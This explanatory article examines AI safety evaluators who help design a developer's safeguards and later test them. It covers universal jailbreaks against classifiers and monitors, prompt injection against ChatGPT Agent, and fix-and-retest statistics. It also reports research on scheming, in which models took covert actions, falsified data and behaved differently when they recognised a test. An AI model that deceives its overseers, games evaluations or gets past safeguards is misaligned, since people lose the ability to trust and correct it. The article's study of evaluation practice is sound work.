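# Safety evaluators who help design an AI model's safeguards and later test them

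## What safety evaluators do and when they take on two roles

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model is a test or review of what the model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards, the measures meant to keep it from causing harm, work. The developer, the company that builds and releases the model, does much of this work itself. It also uses outside evaluators, including nonprofit groups, consulting firms and government institutes. Some of these evaluators have a dual role. They advise the developer on how to strengthen its safeguards and later report on whether the same safeguards work, so they are partly judging their own contribution. Auditors use the term self-review for judging work that one earlier made, advised on or approved.

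### Safeguards, and what a test of them can claim

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Developers can train the model itself to refuse certain requests. They can also add a filter, a separate program that reads what the user types, or what the model is about to answer, and blocks whatever looks dangerous. Monitoring users over time may also catch someone who spreads a suspicious project over many innocent-looking questions. The glossary in OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines safeguards as protections "applied around a model or product", which fits filters and monitors better than refusal training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, counts training a model to behave well among the mitigations that an outsider may have to check. The wider sense, which includes training, is more useful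 because an evaluator can advise on any of these measures.

Developers usually work in two stages, according to the Frontier Model Forum. First they measure whether the model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability, such as being able to give substantial help with a biological weapon. If it has, they add safeguards, then assess whether the remaining risk is low enough to go ahead. The two stages use different kinds of evaluation, which support different claims.

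A capability evaluation supports a claim about what the model can do, so testers give it tasks, good tools and a generous budget, and see how far it gets. A safeguard evaluation supports a claim about what an attacker cannot do. This is harder to establish, because one successful attack proves that the safeguard can be beaten, while even a hundred failed attacks don't prove that the next one would fail. The reader has to trust that the testers tried what a clever attacker would have tried. OpenAI therefore wants safeguard testers to mount the strongest credible attack for the kind of adversary in question, and to report how much effort they spent on it.

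A test that Britain's AI Security Institute ran on OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 shows how much this can matter. The institute's experts found a universal jailbreak, a single attack pattern that gets past the safeguards on many different requests. They then built a custom tool that carried the jailbreak from one turn of the conversation to the next and applied it to every malicious cyber question OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI concluded that testers who stick to simpler prompting can support only a narrower claim.

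Capability scores also depend on effort. In the same institute's tests of hacking ability, raising the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the upper limit. But self-review is a problem mostly in safeguard evaluations, because outside evaluators may well have helped to build the safeguards they test, while they did not build the model's capabilities.

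The two kinds of test can also interfere with each other. Safeguard evaluations study refusals, but in a capability evaluation a refusal hides what the model could have done. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the British institute took that name in February 2025, lists breaking safeguards among the institute's methods for measuring capabilities. An early government test reported both kinds of result on one model, and neither could have been inferred from the other. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* describes how the American and British institutes tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, in 2024. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones. When the testers tried jailbreaks, it also gave answers that the safeguards should have prevented.

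Much safeguard testing is red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail as an attacker or a determined user would. The AI Security Institute described two methods. Experts can work through the defined steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime, or they can start from a loose goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how much the model helps. Both methods are slow and expensive. The institute acknowledged that red-teaming covers fewer areas than automated tests and that testers usually try each scenario only once. The results therefore depend heavily on which scenarios the tester chooses.

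### Who evaluates, and who relies on the result

Developers' own staff run the largest share of these tests. Business Standard's *US AI accord* states the common complaint that the developer is both the creator and the main assessor of its technology. This is the simplest form of self-review, and outside evaluation is meant to prevent it.

Among the outside evaluators, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and SecureBio are nonprofits, and SecureBio specialises in biology. Accenture, a large consulting firm, evaluates models through its AI business, Faculty. Governments also have their own testers, including the British institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had pre-release testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI.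 The field is still small. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, estimated in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide.

The developer is the first to rely on an evaluation, using it to decide whether to release a model or hold it back and repair it. Governments use the results to prepare for new risks. Customers and the public, who can rarely check anything for themselves, take the results as a reason for confidence or alarm. However, the AI Security Institute thought the science was too young for an evaluation to certify that a system is safe.

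Readers outside the developer most need the evaluator to be independent, but they are the least able to tell when it also helped design the safeguards. The developer's engineers know who suggested what and can ask the tester to explain a result. Outside readers usually get a few lines in the report that accompanies a new model, and details of how the testers reached their results can be scant. "Transparency is quite poor overall right now," Conrad Stosz of the evaluation nonprofit Transluce told NPR.

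### Advice in March, a verdict in June

In a hypothetical case, a developer is building a filter to stop its model from answering dangerous biology questions. In March it consults an evaluator, a biologist, and follows the evaluator's advice on which topics to block and how to treat a question that a user splits over several messages. In June it gives the same evaluator the finished filter and asks for a report on whether it works.

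A reader could doubt that report for three reasons, the most familiar of which is money. The developer may be paying for the work, and the evaluator may want to be hired again. Developers can also provide benefits other than cash. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but companies have given it access and tokens. According to NPR, METR has disclosed that such benefits give it a reason to keep relations cordial. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, in which it promotes the use of Anthropic's AI tools in companies.

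The evaluator may also have personal ties to the people who built the filter, such as a shared office, social circle or former employer. METR has disclosed such ties too, including close relationships between some people on a project and staff at AI companies. These ties are hard to avoid in a field this small. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths in their careers.

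Even if the biologist is unpaid, owns no shares, has never met anyone at the company, and sent the March advice by email, testing the filter in June still poses two problems. A finding that the filter fails may also mean that the March advice was wrong or incomplete, and few people enjoy publishing that about themselves. A biologist who would gladly announce the mistake may still miss it, because the topics that came to mind in March are likely to come to mind again in June. If the advice overlooked some way of disguising a dangerous question, the test may overlook it too, and the filter will pass. The report would then be weaker evidence than it looks, though nobody has been dishonest.

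That is the self-review threat, and it varies independently of the other two. A salaried employee of the developer who had no hand in the filter has a financial interest in the outcome but no earlier advice to defend. The reverse is true of the unpaid biologist. Rules aimed at financial conflicts will exclude the employee but allow the biologist. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's requirements for outside evaluators include real independence, meaning no stake in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. The biologist easily meets that requirement.

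### Why both sides want the double role

Having the same evaluator help design safeguards and later test them has considerable advantages. Someone who finds a way past a filter has learned something about how it works and why it failed, and is often the best person to say how to fix it. The developer wants that fix, and the public should too. An evaluator who found a serious hole but withheld the remedy to stay independent for the next test would keep the report independent but leave the safeguard weaker. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the normal process to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before a decision on release.

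Evaluators describe the two jobs together when they write about their work. The AI Security Institute listed, as one benefit of outside evaluation, verification of companies' claims by an evaluator whose legitimacy comes from being independent and having no conflicts of interest. The next benefit it listed was that the evaluator acts as a "constructive partner", whose feedback on particular attacks lets developers improve their safeguards. The institute did not discuss how this independence is affected when the evaluator returns to test a safeguard that its own feedback has improved.

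The Frontier Model Forum says that reviews of a developer's whole argument that a model is safe work best when they include repeated rounds of feedback between reviewers and developers. It also wants reviewers to have enough independence "to challenge embedded assumptions". This creates the same tension, because after several rounds of feedback some of those assumptions will be the reviewers' own.

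Shortage of time is another reason evaluators take on both roles. SecureBio agreed to five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four. It disclosed this under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations that treats 20 days as often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. On such a schedule, an evaluator who already knows the filter has an advantage over a newcomer, who might spend half the period learning how it works. There may also be no qualified newcomer available, since there are only a few dozen organisations to choose from.

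### The pledges of September 2026

Outside evaluation was a fairly specialised concern until autumn 2026, when the heads of the leading developers publicly committed to it. Public worry had been growing after a series of incidents in which AI agents (systems that act on their own over many steps) hacked targets nobody had told them to attack. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. In a post printed in The Tribune's *Must slow the pace down* (2026), he promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company's systems so they could verify its safety measures, report on incidents and assess models during training. Sam Altman of OpenAI answered the same day that "we will do the same", the Financial Express reported in *‘We must slow the pace’*.

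On 29 September the commitment spread to most of the industry's largest companies, when President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord at the White House. The accord, quoted in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, sets out four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any faults, put a board committee in charge of oversight, and "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls work as intended. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

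Anthropic was the first to start carrying out its promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that by mid-October six METR staff had offices at the company as embedded evaluators, which are outsiders with access close to an employee's. It also reported that SecureBio and Faculty were working with narrower access. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed writing both outside testing and embedded evaluators into law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

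This raises demand for a small number of experts, with little agreement on what makes one independent. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* pointed out that the accord does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which experts already regard as a weakness, according to Reuters. The clause on external evaluators would not stop a developer from choosing a biologist who had already advised on its filter, and a developer in a hurry would have good practical reasons to do so.

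## How evaluators come to shape the safeguards they test

The biologist who advised on the filter in March wrote no code and set no rules. Some real evaluators have done even less, commenting only on how a developer runs its own tests. Others have supplied the criteria that a filter enforces, or built exercises that a developer used to train its model. The more an evaluator contributes, the more of a later test concerns its own work. Involvement alone doesn't show that an evaluator was lenient, and some of the evaluators below reported results that were unfavorable to the developer.

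### Comments on the method

In the slightest involvement on record, outside assessors reviewed a test rather than a safeguard. In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, a pair of models that anyone could download and retrain. To learn how dangerous a malicious user might make them, its staff retrained them to be as dangerous as they could. Few outsiders had the equipment to repeat this, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method and results, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

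During the review, which took several weeks, OpenAI shared records of the test runs and the assessors sent back recommendations, some of which changed the final procedure. The assessors were therefore confirming results from a method they had partly revised, which is a mild form of self-review. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. This makes the self-review easier to judge, because readers can see which parts of the method came from the assessors.

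### Feedback on versions of a filter

Anthropic calls its filters against dangerous content Constitutional Classifiers. To make one, its staff write a "constitution" of ordinary-language rules about what the model may and may not help with, generate artificial conversations from those rules, and train the filter on the conversations. The American CAISI and the British AI Security Institute tested several versions of the filters before Anthropic released the models the filters protected, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

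These bodies had combined testing with advice from the start. When the American institute that later became CAISI signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, it planned to examine major new models before release and give the companies feedback on safety improvements, according to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The British AI Security Institute also describes helping developers as one purpose of its testing.

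The fullest account is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The work began with consultations and grew into continuous testing. Anthropic gave the testers early prototypes of the filters and versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also shared the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, and the detailed policy on which requests the filters should block. Testers could see the score a filter gave each attempt, so they knew how close they had come. During critical phases the two sides were in contact every day.

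The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used them to strengthen the filters. One universal jailbreak exposed a problem so serious that Anthropic redesigned the safeguard's architecture instead of patching it. The testers later built an automated system for improving attacks, which produced another universal jailbreak. Anthropic was still using that jailbreak to improve its defences when it published the account in September 2025.

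The testers had in effect written part of the brief for the redesigned version. If they then tested it against the same class of attack and it held, the result would confirm that the repair worked, but it would be much weaker evidence about attacks neither side had thought of. However, these testers kept finding serious flaws in a safeguard they had already helped to improve, so whatever effect helping had on their judgement, it didn't stop them from looking. But they were looking for faults at the time, and nobody was asking them to sign a statement that the filter was good enough.

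Their advice went beyond individual flaws. Anthropic credits both bodies with helping it decide what evidence it needed to support its assumptions about threats, and how to monitor a model after release. An evaluator who has advised on what evidence is sufficient may later have to judge whether the developer has produced it, which is a second way the evaluator could end up reviewing its own work.

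Anthropic openly described the help in a post devoted to it. It also called the testers independent, but didn't discuss whether the help affected their independence. It gave examples of the flaws the testers found, but no figure for how well the finished filters held up against them. OpenAI published a parallel account, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), on the same day, and the US agency NIST published its own notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

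A year later, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving the British institute access, although similar American organisations had it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. The British government replied that the institute still works closely with Anthropic and others "to make models safer", according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The developer decides whether an evaluator can test a model before release, so an evaluator can lose that role, at least for one release, while remaining an adviser.

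Private firms can build up the same kind of familiarity. Four red-teaming firms tried to break GPT-6 Astra's safeguards before its release, according to the safety report OpenAI published with the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI says it has long worked with these firms, and that over several launches they have come to know its policies, its criteria and how its safeguards work. The firms could see which stage of the defences had blocked an attack, and OpenAI asked them to submit their attempts so that it could fix any weaknesses they found. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

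OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop software exploits, which OpenAI then countered. These searches could read the model's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, and they used an enormous amount of computing power. They may also have come first, in which case the firms were attacking a safeguard that OpenAI had already repaired. The results therefore don't show that the firms had grown too familiar with the system. OpenAI doesn't name the firms in its account of this testing or list what each contributed to earlier safeguards, so readers can't tell how much of the defence is based on their previous advice.

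### Supplying the criteria for a filter

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after nuclear weapons and works against their spread, supplied the content of a safeguard rather than only feedback on one. Anthropic says it "co-developed" the resulting classifier with the NNSA and the department's national laboratories. The classifier is meant to separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

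The NNSA began as a tester, and its staff spent a year red-teaming Claude models in a secure environment. They used that experience to write a list of indicators that distinguish a dangerous conversation from a benign one, and kept it at a classification level that let them share it with a private company. Anthropic's teams turned the list into a working classifier.

Testing the classifier was awkward because the NNSA could not share its secrets with Anthropic, and Anthropic could not share user conversations with the NNSA. Anthropic instead used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test cases, some dangerous and some harmless. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier using the agency's comments, and the two repeated the process.

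The NNSA supplied the criteria and the sample prompts, Anthropic built the classifier and ran the test, and the NNSA checked the answers. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, so 96.2% of its labels were correct. For these figures to hold, nearly three-quarters of the test cases must have been dangerous. Most real traffic is harmless, since very few people ask a chatbot about building a nuclear weapon. A test with relatively few harmless cases is a weak guide to how often the classifier will flag harmless queries in real use.

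The same agency also supplied the classifier's indicators and the prompts behind the test, so anything its experts overlooked would probably have been missing from both, as with the biologist's list of topics. A similar gap appeared with harmless conversations once the classifier was running on real traffic. Events in the Middle East led many people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier wrongly flagged some of those conversations. Anthropic reported these errors and explained that another tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, recognised the conversations as discussion of the news.

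Anthropic also described one check that depended less on the shared material. The classifier flagged deliberately alarming prompts that some of Anthropic's red-teamers were sending to its models as part of their routine work. The red-teamers didn't know the classifier was running, so they couldn't tailor their prompts to help it or beat it. Anthropic didn't say how many prompts they sent or how many got through.

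This account comes entirely from Anthropic, which presented the agency's contribution as a strength and a model for other developers. Anthropic has a good case on expertise, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and a complete outsider could hardly have written the indicators. But that secrecy also makes it hard to find a second tester who knows enough to check them.

### Building the training and running the tests

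When the safeguard is training, an evaluator may help design the training as well as the tests. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models and tests new models before release, worked with OpenAI on reducing what both call scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Because scheming is hard to observe directly, the researchers counted covert actions, cases in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to its task.

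According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), they wrote a short set of principles against deception and trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about the principles before acting. The researchers hoped that a model that had learned the principles would apply them in unfamiliar situations, whereas one that had learned only which acts are punished might just hide those acts better. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test settings, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

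According to OpenAI's closing note, OpenAI led most of the training and provided the infrastructure, while Apollo led the evaluations and the analysis. Apollo also built training environments, the simulated situations in which the models practised. Both teams had the training and test data. Apollo therefore helped produce the behaviour and then led its measurement, so it was much more closely involved than an evaluator that only sends a developer a list of flaws.

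The researchers tried to guard against the possibility that a model might do well only because the test resembled its training. Different researchers built the training and test environments independently, using different methods and targeting different uses of the model. OpenAI did not specify whether the two groups worked for different organisations. The separation is useful either way, though less so if the two groups shared ideas about what scheming looks like.

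OpenAI also tested the trained model on an internal set of conversations resembling everyday use, where deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. The internal set measured deception differently, and OpenAI warned against comparing the two results directly, so the gap between the thirtyfold and twofold reductions doesn't show that the evaluators were biased by testing their own work. OpenAI said it did not fully understand why the reduction was smaller. One possible explanation is that the training made the models better at recognising tests. When the researchers removed signs of that recognition from a model's reasoning, it schemed more. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the model recognised it was being tested, which would have misled an evaluator with no part in the training just as easily.

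Apollo had evaluated OpenAI's models since GPT-4o in 2024 and continued to do so. They renewed their partnership in the announcement of the joint study. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records evaluations of seven models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, and Apollo then tested an eighth, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-5 after the joint study's experiments but a month before announcing them.

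Apollo's report on Astra was not lenient. In one simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo pointed out that Astra often remarked in its reasoning that it was being tested, doing so in about half the samples at the highest reasoning setting, and that the whole evaluation had lasted three days. It concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

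In the system card's account of this evaluation, OpenAI does not mention that Apollo had earlier worked with it on training against scheming. The omission matters only if that work influenced how Astra was trained. OpenAI says it taught Astra with a large and varied set of examples of how its principles apply in practice. This sounds related to the joint method, but OpenAI doesn't name the method or rule it out, so a reader can't tell whether Apollo was testing a safeguard derived from its own work.

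### Writing the rulebook

METR's influence on safeguards is harder to trace than Apollo's because it is broader and less tied to any one model. Most leading developers now have a safety framework, a document that commits them to measuring a model's abilities and adding safeguards to match. METR made an early prototype of this approach and says many developers have since adopted policies based on it.

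METR now also reviews risk reports, in which a developer working under such a framework sets out how dangerous its models are and whether its precautions are adequate. METR didn't write the report or choose the precautions, so it can check the facts and reasoning as an outsider. It is less of an outsider to the idea of basing safeguards on measured ability, which it put forward. If a report argued that a model could have lighter safeguards because it scored below some threshold of ability, METR might examine the measurement strictly but be slow to question whether safeguards should depend on measured ability.

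There is some evidence that METR isn't bound by its original proposal. Its early research was mainly about what AI agents can do. METR says it has more recently studied whether agents might take actions that nobody intended, and whether anyone would detect and stop them. These questions go beyond the simple link between ability and protection.

METR's influence on the rules is also growing. It has a contract to advise the European AI Office, the European Union's AI regulator, on methods for assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems. A developer may eventually meet METR's ideas in its own framework, in the regulator's method and in an outside review. Agreement among these seemingly separate checks would be weaker evidence than agreement among three groups that had worked out their methods independently.

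Not everything METR does raises this problem. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it set out to measure how well the model handled software tasks, a capability that METR had no part in building. In a note on independence at the top of its report, METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. Such a note helps readers assess whether an evaluator could speak freely, which is a different question from whether it was judging its own ideas.

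### Firms that sell both defences and tests

An evaluator could also develop safeguards as a business and then test a model that uses them. OpenAI describes Irregular, one of Astra's outside evaluators, as a security lab that both develops defences and evaluates AI systems. Irregular's work on Astra was a capability evaluation, with 226 challenges in finding and exploiting weaknesses in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. OpenAI does not say that Irregular built any of Astra's safeguards, and even if it had, they would hardly affect a capability score.

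Irregular therefore has both a testing business and a defence business, but this doesn't show that it has graded its own product. A rule that barred every firm with a defence business from testing would miss this distinction. It would stop Irregular from measuring hacking ability, where it has nothing of its own to defend, but would still allow the unpaid biologist to test.

### The developer's own team

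Self-review is most complete when the people who built a safeguard also design its test and write up the result. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new version of its classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who all work at Anthropic, describe both the system and the attempts to break it. They estimate that red-teamers spent 1,736 hours on the final version and made about 198,000 attempts.

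Most of the red-teaming was done through a bounty programme run with the security company HackerOne, which offered up to $35,000 for a successful attack. Two of the paper's authors also did red-teaming. The paid attackers had a strong reason to succeed, which removes the simplest worry about a team testing its own work, that nobody was really trying to break it.

The team nevertheless decided what would count as a successful attack. It chose eight dangerous questions and had a language model score each answer against a list of the details that a model without safeguards would give. An answer counted if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score, and the team classed an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced such answers to more than five of the eight questions. In the final version, the attackers found one high-risk vulnerability after 30 hours of work, but no attack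 that succeeded on all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues compare this result with those for three earlier designs.

| Version of the classifiers | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| Single filter that reads question and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
| Two-stage filter | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
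| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The trend looks good, but the counts are small. Suppose the final version had been no better than the previous generation. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, and there would still have been about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Against the two-stage filter the evidence is weaker still, since a result this good would occur about half the time with no improvement at all. (Both figures assume that attempts are independent of one another, which is generous, because an attacker usually refines one idea over many tries.)

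Before testing the two-stage filter, the team also replaced half of the questions, raised the rewards for attacks that worked on many questions, and gave the attackers practice questions with the marking scheme. Those changes should have helped the attackers, so they probably don't explain the falling rate. But they show how many choices a team makes when it designs a test of its own system, any of which could change the result.

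The team was less careful about one choice in a separate experiment, which combined two kinds of detector. It chose how much weight to give each detector by finding what scored best on the test set, then reported that score, which tends to make the combination look better than it is. The effect was probably small, because Cunningham and colleagues also found that equal weights did nearly as well. In the same experiment, they had been careful to use only attacks from people whose attempts were never used to train the classifiers. Even a team that careful can be lax about another step, and an outside tester with a fresh set of attacks would have caught the lapse.

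The paper's most telling evidence is in a footnote about the two-stage filter. In the developer's bounty programme, 569,000 attempts produced no single attack that got past the filter on all the questions with answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. The programme, run under rules written by the designers, had therefore given too favourable a picture of the filter. This doesn't prove that the team's closeness to the system was to blame, since the experts may have been more skilled or better equipped than the bounty hunters.

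Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, omits that footnote. It reports the 1,700 hours, the single vulnerability and the absence of any universal jailbreak against the final version. In the paper, Cunningham and colleagues thank CAISI, the AI Security Institute and FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, for red-teaming various versions of the system, but they don't report what any of the three found in the final version.

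## What testing, repairing and retesting does to the evidence

In fix-and-retest, the same evaluator tests a safeguard again after each repair. The safeguard usually improves with each pass, but the results become harder to interpret, even when nobody is lenient or careless.

### Seven attacks and seven patches

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which browses the web and runs code for its users. OpenAI thought the agent might be able to help a novice create a biological weapon, and for the first time its case for releasing a model depended on safeguards rather than on a lack of dangerous ability. The British AI Security Institute attacked those safeguards over four rounds and found seven universal jailbreaks, all of which OpenAI patched, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025).

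OpenAI didn't report any round in which the institute looked for universal jailbreaks and found none, so this wasn't a test that the safeguards first failed and then passed. The institute did the early rounds on a different model, o3, with an older set of safeguards, and its attacks later worked on early versions of ChatGPT Agent as well. When OpenAI published the system card, it had repaired all seven vulnerabilities but had not yet sent the repaired system back for more testing, so there was no published measurement by the institute of the version that people were about to use.

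*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch from the week after the release, objected that red-teamers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, "so now it's unclear how hard it is to find vulnerabilities". OpenAI's argument for release depended on how hard this was. The company acknowledged that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after launch, but considered the risk acceptable mainly because finding one would be hard, because it might ban users who tried, and because it expected to learn of new jailbreaks and respond to them. The seven attacks showed that earlier versions could be broken, and the patches made that harder by an unknown amount.

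At least one more way in turned up within weeks. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, it used the same monitoring models as in ChatGPT Agent, so it reprinted their earlier test scores instead of testing them separately again. The institute found several ways past GPT-5's own refusals, and one of them also got past every other layer. OpenAI was still patching it when it published GPT-5's system card. (GPT-5 was a new model, so this doesn't prove that any of the seven patches had failed. But the attack did have to beat monitors that OpenAI had been improving with the institute's help since May.)

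Technical problems can also prevent evaluators from retesting the final version. The institute developed its universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, and OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how effective the final version was.

Software engineers have long been able to judge a program that testers have been repairing either by testing the finished version or by extrapolating from the history of failures and fixes. Extrapolation uses data that already exist, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that it relies on the trend continuing and on the last fix not having made things worse. Both approaches also need test cases that resemble what the program will meet in use. Nobody has such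 test cases for a safeguard, because they would have to be a representative sample of what future attackers will try.

ChatGPT Agent's 95% score at ignoring irrelevant instructions that attackers plant on web pages partly reflects how well OpenAI dealt with attacks it already knew about. OpenAI had built the test from scenarios its red-teamers had found, and had also used their work to guide its defences. On a harder test, in which attackers use a page to make the agent fetch and leak sensitive data, ChatGPT Agent resisted 67% of the time, compared with 75% for one of its predecessors. Some press coverage still treated the repaired rounds as proof of strength. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* declared that the results "speak for themselves" and cited the 95% score.

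### Reusing a test to steer training

Critics make a related point about developers' own tests. A developer can run the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training, adjust the training whenever a score looks bad, and release the first version that passes. This guarantees that the released model passes, so passing is weak evidence of what the model is like. The model may have learned to behave well in general, or only in situations like those in the tests. It may also have passed by luck, while nearly identical snapshots would fail a similar test.

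Changing the tests as training goes on reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A developer that keeps inventing new attacks will still tend to stop when its best current attacks no longer work, even though the model may have flaws the developer hasn't thought to attack. Reusing a test weakens the evidence more when training followed the test closely. Checking a score a few times does much less harm than training on the test cases themselves.

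OpenAI used a set of universal jailbreaks that the institute had found against its monitors both to improve the monitors and to measure them. A good score on that set shows little more than that the repairs worked. The published test of the ChatGPT Agent monitor also included jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The monitor caught 84% of the dangerous content in the whole test, but it's hard to know which way the past misses bias that figure. Including them made the test harder, but training on them would have made it easier, and OpenAI didn't say whether it had trained on them.

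OpenAI described a later repair more carefully. An automated search had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards running. After further work on the safeguards, the rate fell to 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) specifies that the 0% figure applies to that jailbreak.

In its guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI warns that a model can do well on a reused test because it has seen the answers, and recommends private or newly written tasks where possible. Its list of what a report should cover includes the system tested, the effort spent and the checks for misleading results. The list doesn't include earlier rounds of repair, so an evaluator could follow it without telling readers that a clean result came after four rounds of patching.

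### A safeguard with 20 flaws

A small calculation shows how misleading a clean test result can be. Suppose a safeguard has 20 flaws, and the tester's methods can reach 12 of them. The other eight might involve a language the tester doesn't read or a trick the tester hasn't thought of. In each round, the tester has a 50% chance of finding each reachable flaw that remains. The developer repairs every flaw the tester finds and never introduces a new one.

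A reachable flaw has a one in 16 chance (0.5⁴) of surviving four rounds, and a one in 32 chance (0.5⁵) of surviving those four and being caught in the fifth. The probability that the fifth round finds none of the 12 flaws is therefore (1 − 0.5⁵)¹², or about 68%.

| Round | Flaws found, on average | Chance of finding nothing | Flaws left afterwards, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.02% | 14 |
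| 2 | 3 | 3% | 11 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 20% | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 46% | 8.75 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 68% | 8.38 |

Although the number of flaws found halves each round, the number left in the safeguard approaches eight rather than zero. The clean fifth round gives no information about those eight, because a safeguard without them would have had the same 68% chance of a clean round.

Suppose a newcomer as skilled as the first tester takes over for the fifth round. The newcomer can also reach about 60% of flaws and has an even chance of finding each of those, but which flaws the newcomer can reach doesn't depend on the first tester's methods. The newcomer would find nothing only about 5% of the time. The same safeguard would therefore usually pass with the old tester and nearly always fail with the new one, even though the two are equally skilled.

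In real cases, some repairs also remove flaws that nobody had found, especially when the developer redesigns a whole safeguard, as Anthropic did after one attack on its classifiers. Other repairs create new flaws. Testers also learn new methods, so they can find or exploit flaws that they couldn't before. In July 2025, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that it initially thought no attacker could exploit. It then combined them with a method of hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. A tester who keeps learning will eventually find some of the eight flaws, but a round that finds nothing still can't show how many are left.

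### Why two teams miss the same flaw

The eight unreachable flaws would matter less if the safeguard's designers had already thought of them. The danger is a shared blind spot, a kind of flaw that designer and tester both miss. The mathematics of these blind spots comes from the 1980s, when engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and using the majority output. This works best if the programs fail independently, so that one is usually right when another is wrong.

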